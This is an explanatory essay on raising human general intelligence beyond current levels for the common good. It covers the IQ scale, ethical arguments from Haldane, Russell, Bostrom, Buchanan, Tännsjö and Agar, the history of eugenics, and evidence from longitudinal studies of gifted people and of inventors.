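# Enhancing General Intelligence Beyond Human Levels for the Common Good

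## What would it mean to raise general intelligence beyond human levels?

Human intelligence enhancement means deliberately raising people's mental abilities above the level they would otherwise have reached. Schooling and coffee do this modestly. Some philosophers, scientists and futurists want to raise the general ability to learn and reason well above its present range, using drugs, brain implants, embryo selection or changes to DNA. They argue that more capable minds could solve problems that harm everyone. Critics answer that greater intelligence does not necessarily make people kinder, and that raising intelligence alone would give people more power to do harm.

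Some intelligence researchers share the ambition. Richard Haier, a psychologist known for brain-imaging studies of intelligence, and his colleagues regard raising individuals' general intelligence as the ultimate goal of their field. In *4 Decisions in Promoting Cognitive Enhancements*, a talk to a workshop at Oxford University, Gottfredson (2009) adopted the working assumption that enhancers should target general intelligence rather than narrower abilities, because its level has the widest effects on individuals and societies. General intelligence in this sense is a statistical construct, and the way psychologists measure it limits what raising it beyond human levels can mean.

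### General intelligence and the IQ scale

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Defining words, doing arithmetic and rotating shapes in the mind look like separate skills, yet across a large group of people the scores correlate positively. Early in the twentieth century the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a common factor lies behind these correlations. Psychologists call it general intelligence, or g, and extract it with a technique called factor analysis. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on test *i* is

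score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* × g + e*ᵢ*

where λ*ᵢ*, the loading, expresses how closely the test tracks g, and e*ᵢ* covers whatever is peculiar to that test, luck included. If the e terms have nothing to do with g or with one another, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Suppose that vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.56 and with shape rotation at 0.48, and that arithmetic correlates with shape rotation at 0.42. The square of the vocabulary loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8, and the same reasoning gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for shape rotation. With dozens of tests the analyst estimates all the loadings together, and usually finds verbal, quantitative, spatial and memory abilities in a layer between g and the single tests.

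Researchers cannot observe g directly. They calculate it from differences between people, so a population of identical minds would yield no g, however able they were. Psychologists still disagree about what in the brain produces g. In everyday terms, Gottfredson describes it as proficiency in learning, reasoning and abstract thinking. It is the ability to accumulate and apply knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself.

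An IQ score estimates g by comparing people with one another. Test publishers usually give a test to a reference sample, work out what share of each age group falls below each raw score, and convert that share into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores 84% of their age group gets 115, and someone who outscores 97.7% gets 130. Because publishers centre every age group on 100, a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old can have the same IQ even though the 25-year-old solves many more of the problems.

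An IQ is therefore a rank, like a runner's place in a race, which gives the order of finishing but not the times. The scale has no zero and no unit of ability, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100. The step from 130 to 145 also may not take as much extra reasoning power as the step from 100 to 115. If a pill improved everyone's reasoning by the same amount, and publishers then collected new reference samples, the average IQ would still be 100, and the gain would appear only when people were scored against the old sample.

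Raw scores on intelligence tests rose for decades without any drug, a trend called the Flynn effect. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) put the rise at 2.5 IQ points per decade in most western countries. They judge that it mostly reflects a change in which specific forms of intelligence people develop, not an increase in general problem-solving ability. If that is right, higher scores are weak evidence of higher general intelligence. To show that it raised general intelligence, a method that promises 20 IQ points would have to produce gains across many different kinds of tests, including ones that nobody had practised.

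### Three meanings of "beyond human levels"

Raising general intelligence beyond human levels can mean making one person more intelligent, changing the makeup of a population, or creating a kind of mind that has never existed. Writers on enhancement switch between these meanings, but evidence for a claim about one may give no support to a claim about another.

A *personal gain* raises a person's ability above what it would otherwise have been. Someone who reaches an IQ of 85 but would otherwise have had an IQ of 70 has gained a great deal, though they are still below average.

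Raising general intelligence could mean having *more people at the top of the present range*, which wouldn't require anyone to be cleverer than the cleverest people alive. A small rise in the population's mean can greatly increase the number of people at the top. Gottfredson calculated what would happen if the mean rose from 100 to 105 and the spread stayed the same. The share of people in her top group, whom she labels innovators, would grow from 5% to 9.2%, and the share in the bottom group would fall from 5% to 2.3%. If the spread also widened, to a standard deviation of 17, the top group would reach 11.5%, but the bottom group would shrink only to 3.9%. The proportional effect is larger at higher scores, and a 5-point rise in the mean would nearly quadruple the number of people above 160. These figures come from a bell curve, not from observation, and they don't establish whether the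 extra people would in fact innovate.

*Ability that no human has had* is the most literal reading, and the IQ scale is least useful for this reading. The table below assumes that IQ scores follow a normal distribution exactly and that the whole world is the reference population.

| Standard deviations above the mean | IQ | Share of people at or above | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
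| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 182 million |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 741 | 10.8 million |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 253,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

On these assumptions, about eight living people would have an IQ of 190 or more, and the world would need nearly a hundred times its present population to contain one person at 205. No test could confirm either estimate, because IQ tests rank people against a reference sample. A sample of 2,000 people would contain on average fewer than three at or above 145 and most likely none at 160. To place someone six standard deviations above the mean (IQ 190) by direct comparison, a publisher would have to test something like a billion people, with questions hard enough to separate the best of them. Real ability also may not follow the normal curve so far from the middle, where a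 small departure could change the rarity many times over. An IQ of 190 or 205 is therefore an extrapolation, best read as "much further out than anyone we can measure".

The same intervention can fall under different meanings for different people. Strong amplification is a cognitive enhancement with an effect on the order of 30 to 50 IQ points or more. A gain of 40 points would bring an average person to 140, a level that about one person in 260 already reaches. It would bring a person at 160 to 200, which the normal curve puts at about one in 76 billion. If every person gained 45 points, almost 11 million people would score above 190 on today's scale. But adding points this way assumes that an IQ point represents the same amount of ability at every level, which IQ scores cannot establish because they only rank people. Convincing evidence of an unprecedented mind would have to come from its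 work, for example from solving problems that the most able people had long failed to solve.

### Enhancement, therapy and the common good

Cognitive enhancement is an intervention that raises mental abilities for a purpose other than curing a disease or defect. Bostrom and Sandberg say it must improve core capacities, such as attention, memory and reasoning, and not just a narrow skill or knowledge of one subject. Their definition includes education, mental training, drugs, implants and external aids such as computers, which they credit with the most dramatic advances so far in people's ability to process information.

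The boundary between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw. Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, describe a woman whose natural ability falls from two standard deviations above average to one because of a neurological disease. In IQ terms, she drops from 130 to 115. Curing her counts as therapy, although she is well above average even while ill. Raising a healthy man's IQ from 70 to 85 counts as enhancement, although he ends up 30 points below her level during her illness. Ordinary genetic variation blurs the boundary further. If a fifth of the population carries a gene variant associated with slightly lower intelligence, it is unclear whether the variant is a defect, and so whether correcting its effect would be therapy. Ageing raises the same difficulty, since restoring an 80-year-old's reaction time to what it was in his twenties could equally be called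 therapy or enhancement.

Bostrom and Roache also ask how far inside the body an intervention has to be to count as enhancement. Spectacles, software that enlarges text and a personal assistant all extend what someone can do, so if enhancements didn't have to be internal to some degree, the term would cover technology in general.

They favour enhancement, and the argument helps their case. The boundary matters most to people who think therapy should be permitted or publicly funded and enhancement should not, a position they call bioconservative. Transhumanists, who advocate enhancement, don't need the boundary because they judge both kinds of intervention by the benefit to the person. But a blurred line still leaves clear cases on either side. Treating a child's lead poisoning is therapy, and taking a healthy adult from an IQ of 130 to 190 would be enhancement wherever the line is drawn.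 The difficult cases mostly involve small gains and low starting points, so they do little to settle whether anyone should attempt strong amplification.

Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to improve moral motives, judgement or conduct. It differs in aim from cognitive enhancement, but one intervention might affect both. A drug that improved self-control could make someone a better student and a less violent neighbour, or it could make a thief more patient without making him less willing to steal. The common good is the welfare of a whole society or of humanity, including future people, as opposed to the advantage of the person enhanced. If someone gets a university place because of a higher IQ and another applicant loses it, the first person benefits but the common good may not.

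### Haldane, Russell and the geneticists of 1939

The dispute over intelligence and morals is about a century old. In February 1923 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper on the future of science to the Heretics, a society in Cambridge. Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*, wrote part of his forecast as an essay by a rather stupid undergraduate 150 years later. In the essay, most children grow outside the womb, and a small number of selected men and women supply the eggs and sperm. Each generation surpasses the last, with more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. The same selection improves both ability and conduct, but Haldane does not explain why it would. He also expected physiologists to find more direct ways of improving people's faculties.

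Haldane himself raised the objection that man armed with science might be like "a baby with a box of matches". He replied that applied science magnifies injustices until people can no longer bear them, and so forces moral progress that preachers and poets had failed to bring about. He pointed to the First World War, which had made the case against war so plain that governments set up the League of Nations. Even so, he thought the prospect hopeful only if mankind could adjust its morality to its powers.

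The philosopher Bertrand Russell soon answered him in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), arguing that science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully, whatever those purposes are. Russell conceded that intelligence would be enough to make the world almost a paradise if people acted rationally on their own long-run interests, which mostly agree with the interests of others. But he thought passion distorts their view of those interests. When they wish to injure a rival, they persuade themselves that the injury will benefit them, and without kindly impulses science makes them only "more cleverly diabolic".

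Russell also had doubts about intelligence as a target. He thought government control of breeding would probably raise average intelligence but harm exceptional ability, since officials would hardly have approved of Dickens's father as a parent. He doubted that the new intelligence tests could measure anything except average intelligence. He also imagined an early form of moral enhancement, in which a secret society of physiologists kidnaps the world's rulers on a single day and injects them with benevolence. But the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, because otherwise they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into soldiers.

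Haldane expected growing power to force morality to improve, whereas Russell thought that decent motives had to come first. Haldane's main example, the League of Nations, failed to prevent a second world war, though he had allowed that it might take "another world-war or two" to convert the majority.

Two weeks into that war, the journal *Nature* printed a statement on "Social Biology and Population Improvement", now known as the Geneticists' Manifesto. Its 23 British and American signatories included Haldane, but historians associate it most closely with the American geneticist Hermann J. Muller. The signatories rejected the idea that good or bad genes belong to particular peoples. They named both intelligence and fellow-feeling among the traits a population should seek to improve. According to Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London, Muller's own proposals also set two priorities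 for breeding decisions, high intelligence and "comradeliness".

All this belonged to eugenics, a movement with a record of coercion that tried to improve populations by influencing who had children. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026), in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, place Haldane among left-wing biologists who attacked the organised movement in Britain. He accepted that a socially responsible eugenics could have value, but he objected to eugenists who opposed help for poor children, because this prolonged the inequality that caused the evils they complained about.

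The manifesto met part of Russell's objection by setting two aims instead of one. It did not answer his point about the physiologists, because someone would still have to want kinder people enough to select for them.

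## Why might greater intelligence serve the common good?

Russell thought that science would only help people carry out the purposes they already had. Today's advocates of enhancement answer that many of those purposes are decent, and that people often fail at them because they don't know how to succeed. Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out in *The Reversal Test* that there are diseases to cure and poverty to relieve, and they think a widespread rise in intelligence could clearly help, even if it were not enough by itself. This claim depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

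### The argument in five premises

1. A shortage of ideas holds back progress on important problems.
2. People with higher general intelligence produce more ideas, and better ones.
3. The benefits reach other people as well as the enhanced.
4. Enough of the added ability goes to good ends.
5. The gains exceed the new risks and costs.

If all five hold, raising general intelligence would serve the common good.

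Only some problems persist because of a shortage of ideas. Alzheimer's disease is one, since nobody knows how to stop it. But an effective measles vaccine has existed since 1963, and tens of thousands of children still die of measles each year because the doses don't reach them. Climate change is a mixture, because making clean energy cheaper depends partly on invention, while sharing the cost between countries depends mostly on agreement. The case for greater intelligence therefore depends on either missing knowledge causing a large share of the world's harm, or cleverer people also finding better ways to deliver vaccines and reach agreements.

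Higher intelligence must also cause the additional ideas. If high test scores and invention go together only because both are more common in prosperous families, raising scores would add no inventions. Thinking must be the slow part of the work, too. A team that designs a drug in a month instead of a year still has to wait for the clinical trial. In 1994 the bioethicist Søren Holm, quoted by Bostrom and Ord, granted that greater intelligence would be a benefit if it led to more prudent decisions and useful inventions, but he saw little empirical evidence that it did. Economists and psychologists have since tried to measure such effects.

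Ideas spread easily, because any number of people can use the same formula or vaccine recipe at once. A place at a famous university, however, is a positional good, whose value depends on others having less of it. Holm asked what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. Another critic, Kean Birch, argued that if all parents selected embryos for intelligence, their children would end up in the same position as if nobody had. For greater intelligence to benefit others, a good part of the gain has to consist of things like vaccines, which keep their value when everyone has them.

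People don't have to be selfless to benefit others. An inventor who wants only to get rich can still sell a drug that saves lives. But people can also use intelligence to defend what they already believe. In *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues (2014), who are sympathetic to enhancement, concede that greater intelligence may reduce people's biases but can also serve them. Whether enhancement does more good than harm depends partly on how much damage a malicious minority could do with the same abilities.

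The final comparison must include more than medical side effects. In *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) want enhancements judged case by case, with attention to who has access, what happens to third parties and what else the money could have paid for. A treatment might do more good than harm and still do less good than the same money spent on schools or laboratories. However, Bostrom and Ord note that intelligence can remove dangers as well as create them, for example by helping people control pandemics or notice threats that nobody yet understands.

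The size of the benefit is roughly the product of these conditions. It would shrink if half the gains were positional and disappear if all of them were, no matter how much talent there was.

### Buchanan's productivity argument

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued at length that the benefits of enhancement spread beyond the enhanced person. He thinks the debate has relied on what he calls the Personal Goods Assumption, that the most significant benefits go to the enhanced person, or to the parents if that person is a child. According to Jefferson and colleagues, he traces this assumption to the beliefs that enhancement is zero-sum, so that one person's gain is another's loss, and that it will seriously damage society.

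Buchanan replies that some enhancements would raise productivity, by which he means how well people use their resources to create things they value. A nurse who makes fewer mistakes is more productive in this sense, and so is a songwriter who writes better songs. He counts education, farming techniques and legal institutions as older enhancements that also raised productivity. Education produces both competitive and productive gains. If an extra qualification wins one applicant a job, another applicant loses it, so the gain and loss cancel. But the training may also make the winner's colleagues more productive, or lead to a new medicine, and no one else's loss cancels those benefits.

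Some abilities become more valuable as more people have them. *Enhancing The World* (2012), a post on journalist Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, quotes Buchanan on literacy. The only literate person in the world would have certain advantages, he says, but would live in a much poorer world than one with billions of readers. He expects cognitive enhancement to work similarly. It probably would in research, where able colleagues improve one another's work, but not in a contest for a fixed number of university places.

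If Buchanan is right, individuals would buy too little enhancement. Suppose a treatment costs $10,000 and is worth $8,000 to the person who takes it and $5,000 to everyone else. A self-interested person will refuse it, although the total benefit of $13,000 exceeds the cost. Jefferson and colleagues think this makes a preliminary case for a public subsidy, as with schooling. They accept that concerns about state neutrality, individual rights or the misuse of enhancements might defeat that case.

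Jefferson and colleagues add a benefit of their own, better government. They cite an estimate that completing a US tax return takes an IQ of about 90, which puts the task beyond more than a fifth of adults. Policy on carbon emissions or financial markets is also demanding for voters. Enhancing only the politicians wouldn't be enough, because voters would still have to elect them and watch them for corruption. They also cite a 1969 handbook chapter as evidence that voters may reject candidates whose IQ is more than about 20 points above their own.

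One objection that Jefferson and colleagues discuss is that enhancement might defeat its own purpose, because cleverer scientists would speed up technology and leave voters facing harder questions with no better chance of answering them. They reply that faster science would be a further reason to enhance voters, but this doesn't show that voters would keep up.

An enhanced elite might also become better at lobbying for itself. To test whether its gain would come entirely from other people's losses, Jefferson and colleagues imagine raising every group's political knowledge equally. If that knowledge were useful only for competing, the groups' efforts would cancel out and nobody would be better off. But a country whose citizens all understood politics better would probably be better run, so part of the benefit must be shared. If only one group became more knowledgeable, its rivals' losses could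 still exceed the shared benefit. Jefferson and colleagues claim only that the benefits would outweigh the losses in some cases.

The philosopher Michael Sandel fears that successful people would blame the unsuccessful for not having enhanced themselves and would stop supporting the welfare state. Jefferson and colleagues reply that people are not responsible for genes their parents selected, and that Sandel offers no evidence that anyone would think they are.

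An anonymous reviewer objected that people have taken methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, for decades without any visible rise in good citizenship. Jefferson and colleagues suggest that the drug may not improve thinking much outside the laboratory, that doctors have mainly given it to children with attention disorders, and that other social changes may have hidden a benefit. These explanations are possible, but they leave Jefferson and colleagues relying on future treatments and an analogy with schooling to argue for civic benefits.

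### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord examine the judgement that greater intelligence would make the world worse. They assume that the method of enhancement is medically safe and affordable, and they consider only its consequences, leaving open whether some moral rule forbids it.

They suspect that many critics suffer from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. In one study they describe, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers used to unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable service. The two groups may have had different needs, but such similar results suggest that familiarity had a large influence.

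The reversal test is a way of detecting status quo bias. The test is to ask someone who believes that raising average intelligence would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would have good ones. Almost everyone says no. This implies that a change in either direction would make things worse, so the present level is a local optimum. But most possible levels are not optimal, and neither evolution nor the history of schooling aimed at the level that is best for society, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had arrived at it. Someone who holds this view must therefore explain why the present level is best. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

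For some traits, such as height, a person can oppose both raising and lowering the average without being biased. If everyone were four inches taller, there would be no obvious benefit, and clothes, vehicles and buildings would fit badly.

Bostrom and Ord give several reasons to doubt that natural selection has already found the best level of intelligence. Larger brains needed more food when food was scarce, and the width of the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head, but plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed both constraints. People living on the savanna had little use for numeracy or long concentration on abstract material. Above all, natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not those traits make anyone's life better.

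A critic might instead object that the possible losses from enhancement are larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord reply that enhancement could also bring unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could not have foreseen science, music or poetry. The example is flawed as reassurance, though, because australopithecines died out and never enjoyed these benefits themselves.

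The test also has difficulty with equality. If only rich people could buy the treatment, Bostrom and Ord would ask critics whether slight brain damage among the rich would improve the world. Few would say yes. But Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that, for equality, the present position of a person of average welfare is a local optimum, because making that person either better or worse off increases inequality.

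### The double reversal test

Critics can also accept that the present level of intelligence is not ideal but argue that the burden of changing it would outweigh the benefits. The United States keeps its old units of measurement partly for this reason, though few people doubt that the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test, the double reversal test, with such burdens in mind. It is a story in two stages.

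In one thought experiment, a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and no one can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage. Most people would agree that the population should take the therapy. Many years later the chemical begins to disappear. The brain damage gradually heals, but the therapy's effect remains, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Should they put more of the chemical in the water to keep their intelligence where it is?

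Almost everyone would think that absurd. Yet if the people in the story do nothing, they end up in the same position as if they had enhanced themselves without the accident. Bostrom and Ord argue that if this outcome is good in the story, there is a strong case for thinking it good in reality. The story separates two meanings of "keeping the status quo": keeping intelligence at its usual level, which at first requires an intervention, and not intervening, which later lets intelligence rise. Someone who supports the therapy and rejects the poison has accepted a rise in intelligence with all its consequences, including the difficulties of adjusting to it.

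Bostrom and Ord also imagine a long series of such accidents, each followed by a therapy and a recovery. By the end, average intelligence is far above today's. They ask at which point people should have refused the therapy or kept the poison.

### Institutions built around present abilities

The strongest reply to both tests is that the present level of intelligence may be best for a reason that involves no coincidence. People have built schools, jobs, tax codes and courts around the abilities that people actually have. Let *x* be average ability and *x*₀ the level that existing institutions suit. The value of a given level of ability is then

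V(*x*) = B(*x*) − C(|*x* − *x*₀|)

where B is the benefit of ability and C is the cost of a mismatch between people and institutions. Even if B always rises with *x*, V can peak at *x*₀, provided that the cost of mismatch at first grows faster than the benefit. And since people would have built institutions around whatever level they had, no lucky accident is needed to explain why the peak lies where they are.

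Bostrom and Ord argue that the lasting benefits of greater intelligence can outweigh the one-time disruption of adjusting to it. Suppose greater ability brings 1 unit of benefit a year and adjusting institutions does 20 units of harm. The change would be a net loss for the first two decades and a growing net gain after that. They add that governments already rewrite school curricula for trivial reasons, and that less clever parents already raise clever children.

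Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, gives a reason to doubt that schools and employers would have to adjust only once. If enhancement technology keeps improving quickly, each enhanced cohort risks losing out to the next in the competition for important social goods, a situation he calls an "enhanced rat race". Schools and employers might then never finish adjusting. In the example above, if a new generation of treatments arrived every ten years, each adding another 1 unit of benefit a year and requiring another 20 units of adjustment, the total adjustment would exceed the total benefit for about four decades.

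The conservative writer Brendan Foht doubts that people can redesign institutions at will. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Should We Hack Our Biology?* (2012), he describes society as an accumulation of slowly acquired knowledge and customs, and says that attempts to engineer it have gone from abysmal to atrocious. He expects no better from attempts to engineer biology, which is far more complex. His argument is stronger against large, centrally planned changes than against a gradual rise in intelligence, because customs have already adapted to mass literacy.

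The double reversal test weakens the argument from institutions. When the poison disappears, ability rises above the level that institutions suit, and people still wouldn't poison the water to avoid the disruption. But they may refuse partly because they think poisoning anyone is wrong, whatever the consequences. The rise in the story is also small and gradual. Bostrom and Ord say that the reversal test tends to be less conclusive for very large changes, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. Their series of accidents does reach a high level, but in small steps that give institutions time to adapt. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that critics can meet its burden of proof in a way the two overlooked.

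The two tests therefore make a good case for modest, gradual gains. They give little guidance about a sudden rise of 30 to 50 IQ points across a population, and they don't establish how large any benefit would be. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of human intelligence amplification, has applied the reversal test to the dangers of advanced AI.

### Whether intelligence makes its owner's life better

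Productivity and the reversal test both concern society. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö asks whether higher cognitive ability would in itself make a person's life go better. Tännsjö (2009), in *Ought we to enhance our cognitive capacities?*, concludes that it wouldn't, or at least that no evidence suggests it would. He reaches the same answer on each of the main theories of welfare:

- Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Solving harder problems need not be more pleasant than solving easier ones. Tännsjö thinks that a more refined hedonism doesn't change the answer.
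- Desire theories hold that a life goes well when people get what they want. A cleverer person may be better at getting things but may also want things that are harder to get.
- Objective-list theories name goods, such as friendship or knowledge, that improve a life whether or not the person wants them. People can have deep friendships and worthwhile knowledge without exceptional intelligence.

He thinks greater cognitive ability would be directly valuable only under an extreme form of perfectionism, which holds that developing one's capacities is good in itself, and he finds that position implausible.

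Bostrom and Ord's paper contains a possible reply. Almost everyone would think it foolish to lower one's own intelligence by eating lead paint. If becoming slightly less intelligent is bad for a person, then either becoming slightly more intelligent is good or the person happens to be at the best level already. Tännsjö could answer that the value of intelligence to its owner might level off, just as better eyesight adds little for a driver who can already read the road signs. Being on such a plateau would be less of a coincidence than being at a single best level, because a plateau could include many levels of ability. But this view implies that a small loss of intelligence wouldn't matter in itself either. Another reply appeals to refined hedonism. If poetry, music and humour are higher pleasures, and early hominids lacked the minds to enjoy them, then people today may also be missing pleasures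 that they can't imagine.

Greater intelligence could serve the common good even if it did not make the enhanced person happier. Suppose a chemist gains 40 IQ points, is no happier than before, and discovers a cure for pancreatic cancer. Her patients are better off on every theory of welfare that Tännsjö considers. He accepts that people with abilities beyond the normal range might have both good and bad side effects on society. If the benefits to others are real and large enough, they can justify enhancement without any direct gain to the enhanced. But if Tännsjö is right that she would be no happier, the chemist would be taking a medical risk mainly for other people's sake, as a volunteer in a vaccine trial does. Enhancement is therefore harder to justify for a child, who cannot consent to that risk.

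### Agar's case against radical enhancement

According to *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021), the philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks enhancement is generally good but that people can have too much of it. He endorses *moderate* enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings. He rejects *radical* enhancement, which takes them far beyond that, for example to an intellect that dramatically exceeds Einstein's. He argues that if we fully understood what radical enhancement involves, we would prefer to stay much as we are.

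Radical enhancement is hard to evaluate partly because it would change the standards by which people judge it. Someone with a vastly greater intellect might be delighted with the result and no longer care about the family, friends or work that mattered before. It isn't obvious that the later judgement should count for more than the earlier one. Bostrom and Ord accept that a sufficiently radical change might even turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person who existed before. They compare this with growing up, which profoundly changes children's minds, yet nobody thinks it is bad for them. But children grow into a kind of life that adults already know and can help them prepare for, whereas nobody has lived the life of a radically enhanced person.

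Blackford is more sympathetic to radical enhancement than Agar. He points out that people's present values already include some willingness to let those values change, which is how they manage many life-altering choices. He doesn't think this entirely solves the problem for a change so dramatic and unprecedented, so he sees some reason to proceed in increments. People could then judge each step by values fairly close to their own and stop if they disliked the results.

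Agar's line also allows much of what advocates of the common good want. Raising an average person's IQ by 40 points, to 140, would be strong amplification because the gain is large, but it would still be moderate in Agar's sense because millions of people already have that level of ability. A society could multiply its number of highly able researchers this way without producing a mind unlike any that has existed. It would need to cross his line only if some important problems were beyond even the most able people alive. Blackford reports that the philosopher Jonathan Glover suggested in 1984 that humans might one day reach the limit of their capacity to understand the universe, and that their descendants might be grateful to anyone who had raised that limit in advance.

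## What does the evidence say about intelligence and social welfare?

The argument for enhancement depends on two assumptions, that more able people produce more ideas and that other people share the benefit. Psychologists and economists have tested the first by following gifted children for decades. The second is harder to test, because wages, patents and prizes measure what able people gained but little of the benefit to everyone else.

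### What gifted children went on to produce

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, has followed more than 5,000 able Americans. It chose most of them by giving the SAT, a university entrance test meant for students four or five years older, to children of about 12 who had scored in the top 3% on an ordinary school test (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006, *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*). School tests are too easy to separate such children, but their SAT scores varied as widely as those of high school students.

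By age 33, about 25% of the first cohort (the top 1% for ability) had a doctorate, including doctorates in law and medicine. The figure was over 30% in the second cohort (the top 0.5%) and over 50% in the third (the top 0.01%), compared with about 1% of Americans. In the third cohort, 14.5% held a patent, compared with about 1% of American adults, and one participant won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, at 31.

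Published research can benefit anyone, unlike a doctorate, which mainly benefits the person who holds it. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that the first two cohorts had produced 7,572 refereed articles, 85 books and 681 patents about four decades after joining the study. This is an average of between four and five articles for each of the roughly 1,650 participants, but a small minority probably wrote most of them, since only 4.1% had tenure at a major research university.

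Some psychologists have proposed a threshold, often put at an IQ of about 120, above which extra ability no longer helps people create anything. If they were right, strong amplification would do little for people who are already able. Lubinski and Benbow compared the top and bottom quarters of participants within the top 1%, and found the top quarter earned more doctorates, patents and tenured posts at leading universities. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) grouped 1,586 participants by their highest degree. Within each group, those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, so the advantage did not come only from getting into graduate school.

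Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, also find little consistent evidence for a threshold. But across the general population they report a correlation of only 0.19 between cognitive ability and creative achievement in science. If the relationship is linear, people two standard deviations above the mean in ability would average about 0.38 standard deviations above the mean in achievement. Even this small a shift can greatly change the odds of a rare achievement. The correlation may also be an underestimate, because most of the studies relied on self-reported achievements.

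SMPY can't establish that ability alone caused these careers, because high scores can also bring opportunities. The project ran fast-paced courses for gifted children, and universities admit students partly on tests like the SAT. Participants who had more opportunities to study science before university later earned more patents and doctorates, even after researchers partly controlled for maths ability. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist and longstanding critic of IQ testing, doubts that such tests measure the skills scientists need. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The IQ of Smart Fools*, a report of his 2017 talk, he and Karin Sternberg found in two of three trials that admission scores might not correlate with students' skill at forming hypotheses and designing experiments. However, scores predict less among people with similar scores, which may be why they found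 so little correlation.

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced an even more select group, all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school students) between 1981 and 2000. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Gold medallists who took a doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments. The direction is clear, but the multiple is imprecise because fewer than a dozen contestants, about 0.2%, ever won a Fields Medal. Agarwal and Gaule later found that about one in 50 gold medallists wins a major science prize, 40 times the rate for undergraduates at the Massachusetts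 Institute of Technology.

Agarwal and Gaule treat the scores as a measure of problem-solving talent, whether it comes from innate ability or practice. A randomised trial by Gaule and co-authors shows that practice contributes. They gave some students access to an advanced mathematics course, and estimated that students who fully engaged with it learned 0.66 standard deviations more. Among students who later reached the Olympiad, those offered the course did better on one type of problem.

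### Who becomes an inventor

Samples of gifted people include few ordinary people, so they can't show how much invention comes from the rest of the population, but Finnish records can. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) linked income, census and patent records to the intelligence tests that Finnish conscripts take at about 20. Of the 352,668 men in the sample, born between 1961 and 1984, 4,754 (1.3%) had become inventors. The intelligence scores come from the visuospatial part of the test, which involves reasoning about shapes. The table gives four of the study's estimates from one regression, which also controls for region, age and the parents' occupations.

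| Characteristic | Compared with | Added chance of inventing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| IQ in the top 5% | IQ in the fourth tenth from the bottom | 3.5 |
| IQ in the next 5% | IQ in the fourth tenth from the bottom | 2.4 |
| Father has a PhD | Father has basic schooling | 2.8 |
| Father's income in the top 5% | Father's income in the bottom fifth | 0.7 |

The effect of IQ remained when Aghion and colleagues compared brothers close in age. Brothers share parents and usually a home, so family background can't account for the whole relationship, though something else that differs between them might.

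IQ's estimated role in who becomes an inventor depends on which other factors the model includes. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), Aghion and colleagues attribute 66% of the variation their model explains to IQ and 16% to parents' education. *Living the American Dream in Finland*, a 2016 preliminary draft by Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, included the men's own education, which accounted for 81.7% of the explained variation, leaving 16.8% for IQ. The two results are compatible because able boys are more likely to take the degrees that inventors need, so when the model includes the degree, part of IQ's effect is counted as education. Both sets of percentages cover only the variation the model explains, and most of the difference between inventors and other men could lie outside it.

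About 19% of the inventors had an IQ in the top 5%. High ability makes men a good deal more likely to invent something, but only roughly 5% of the men in that top group did so.

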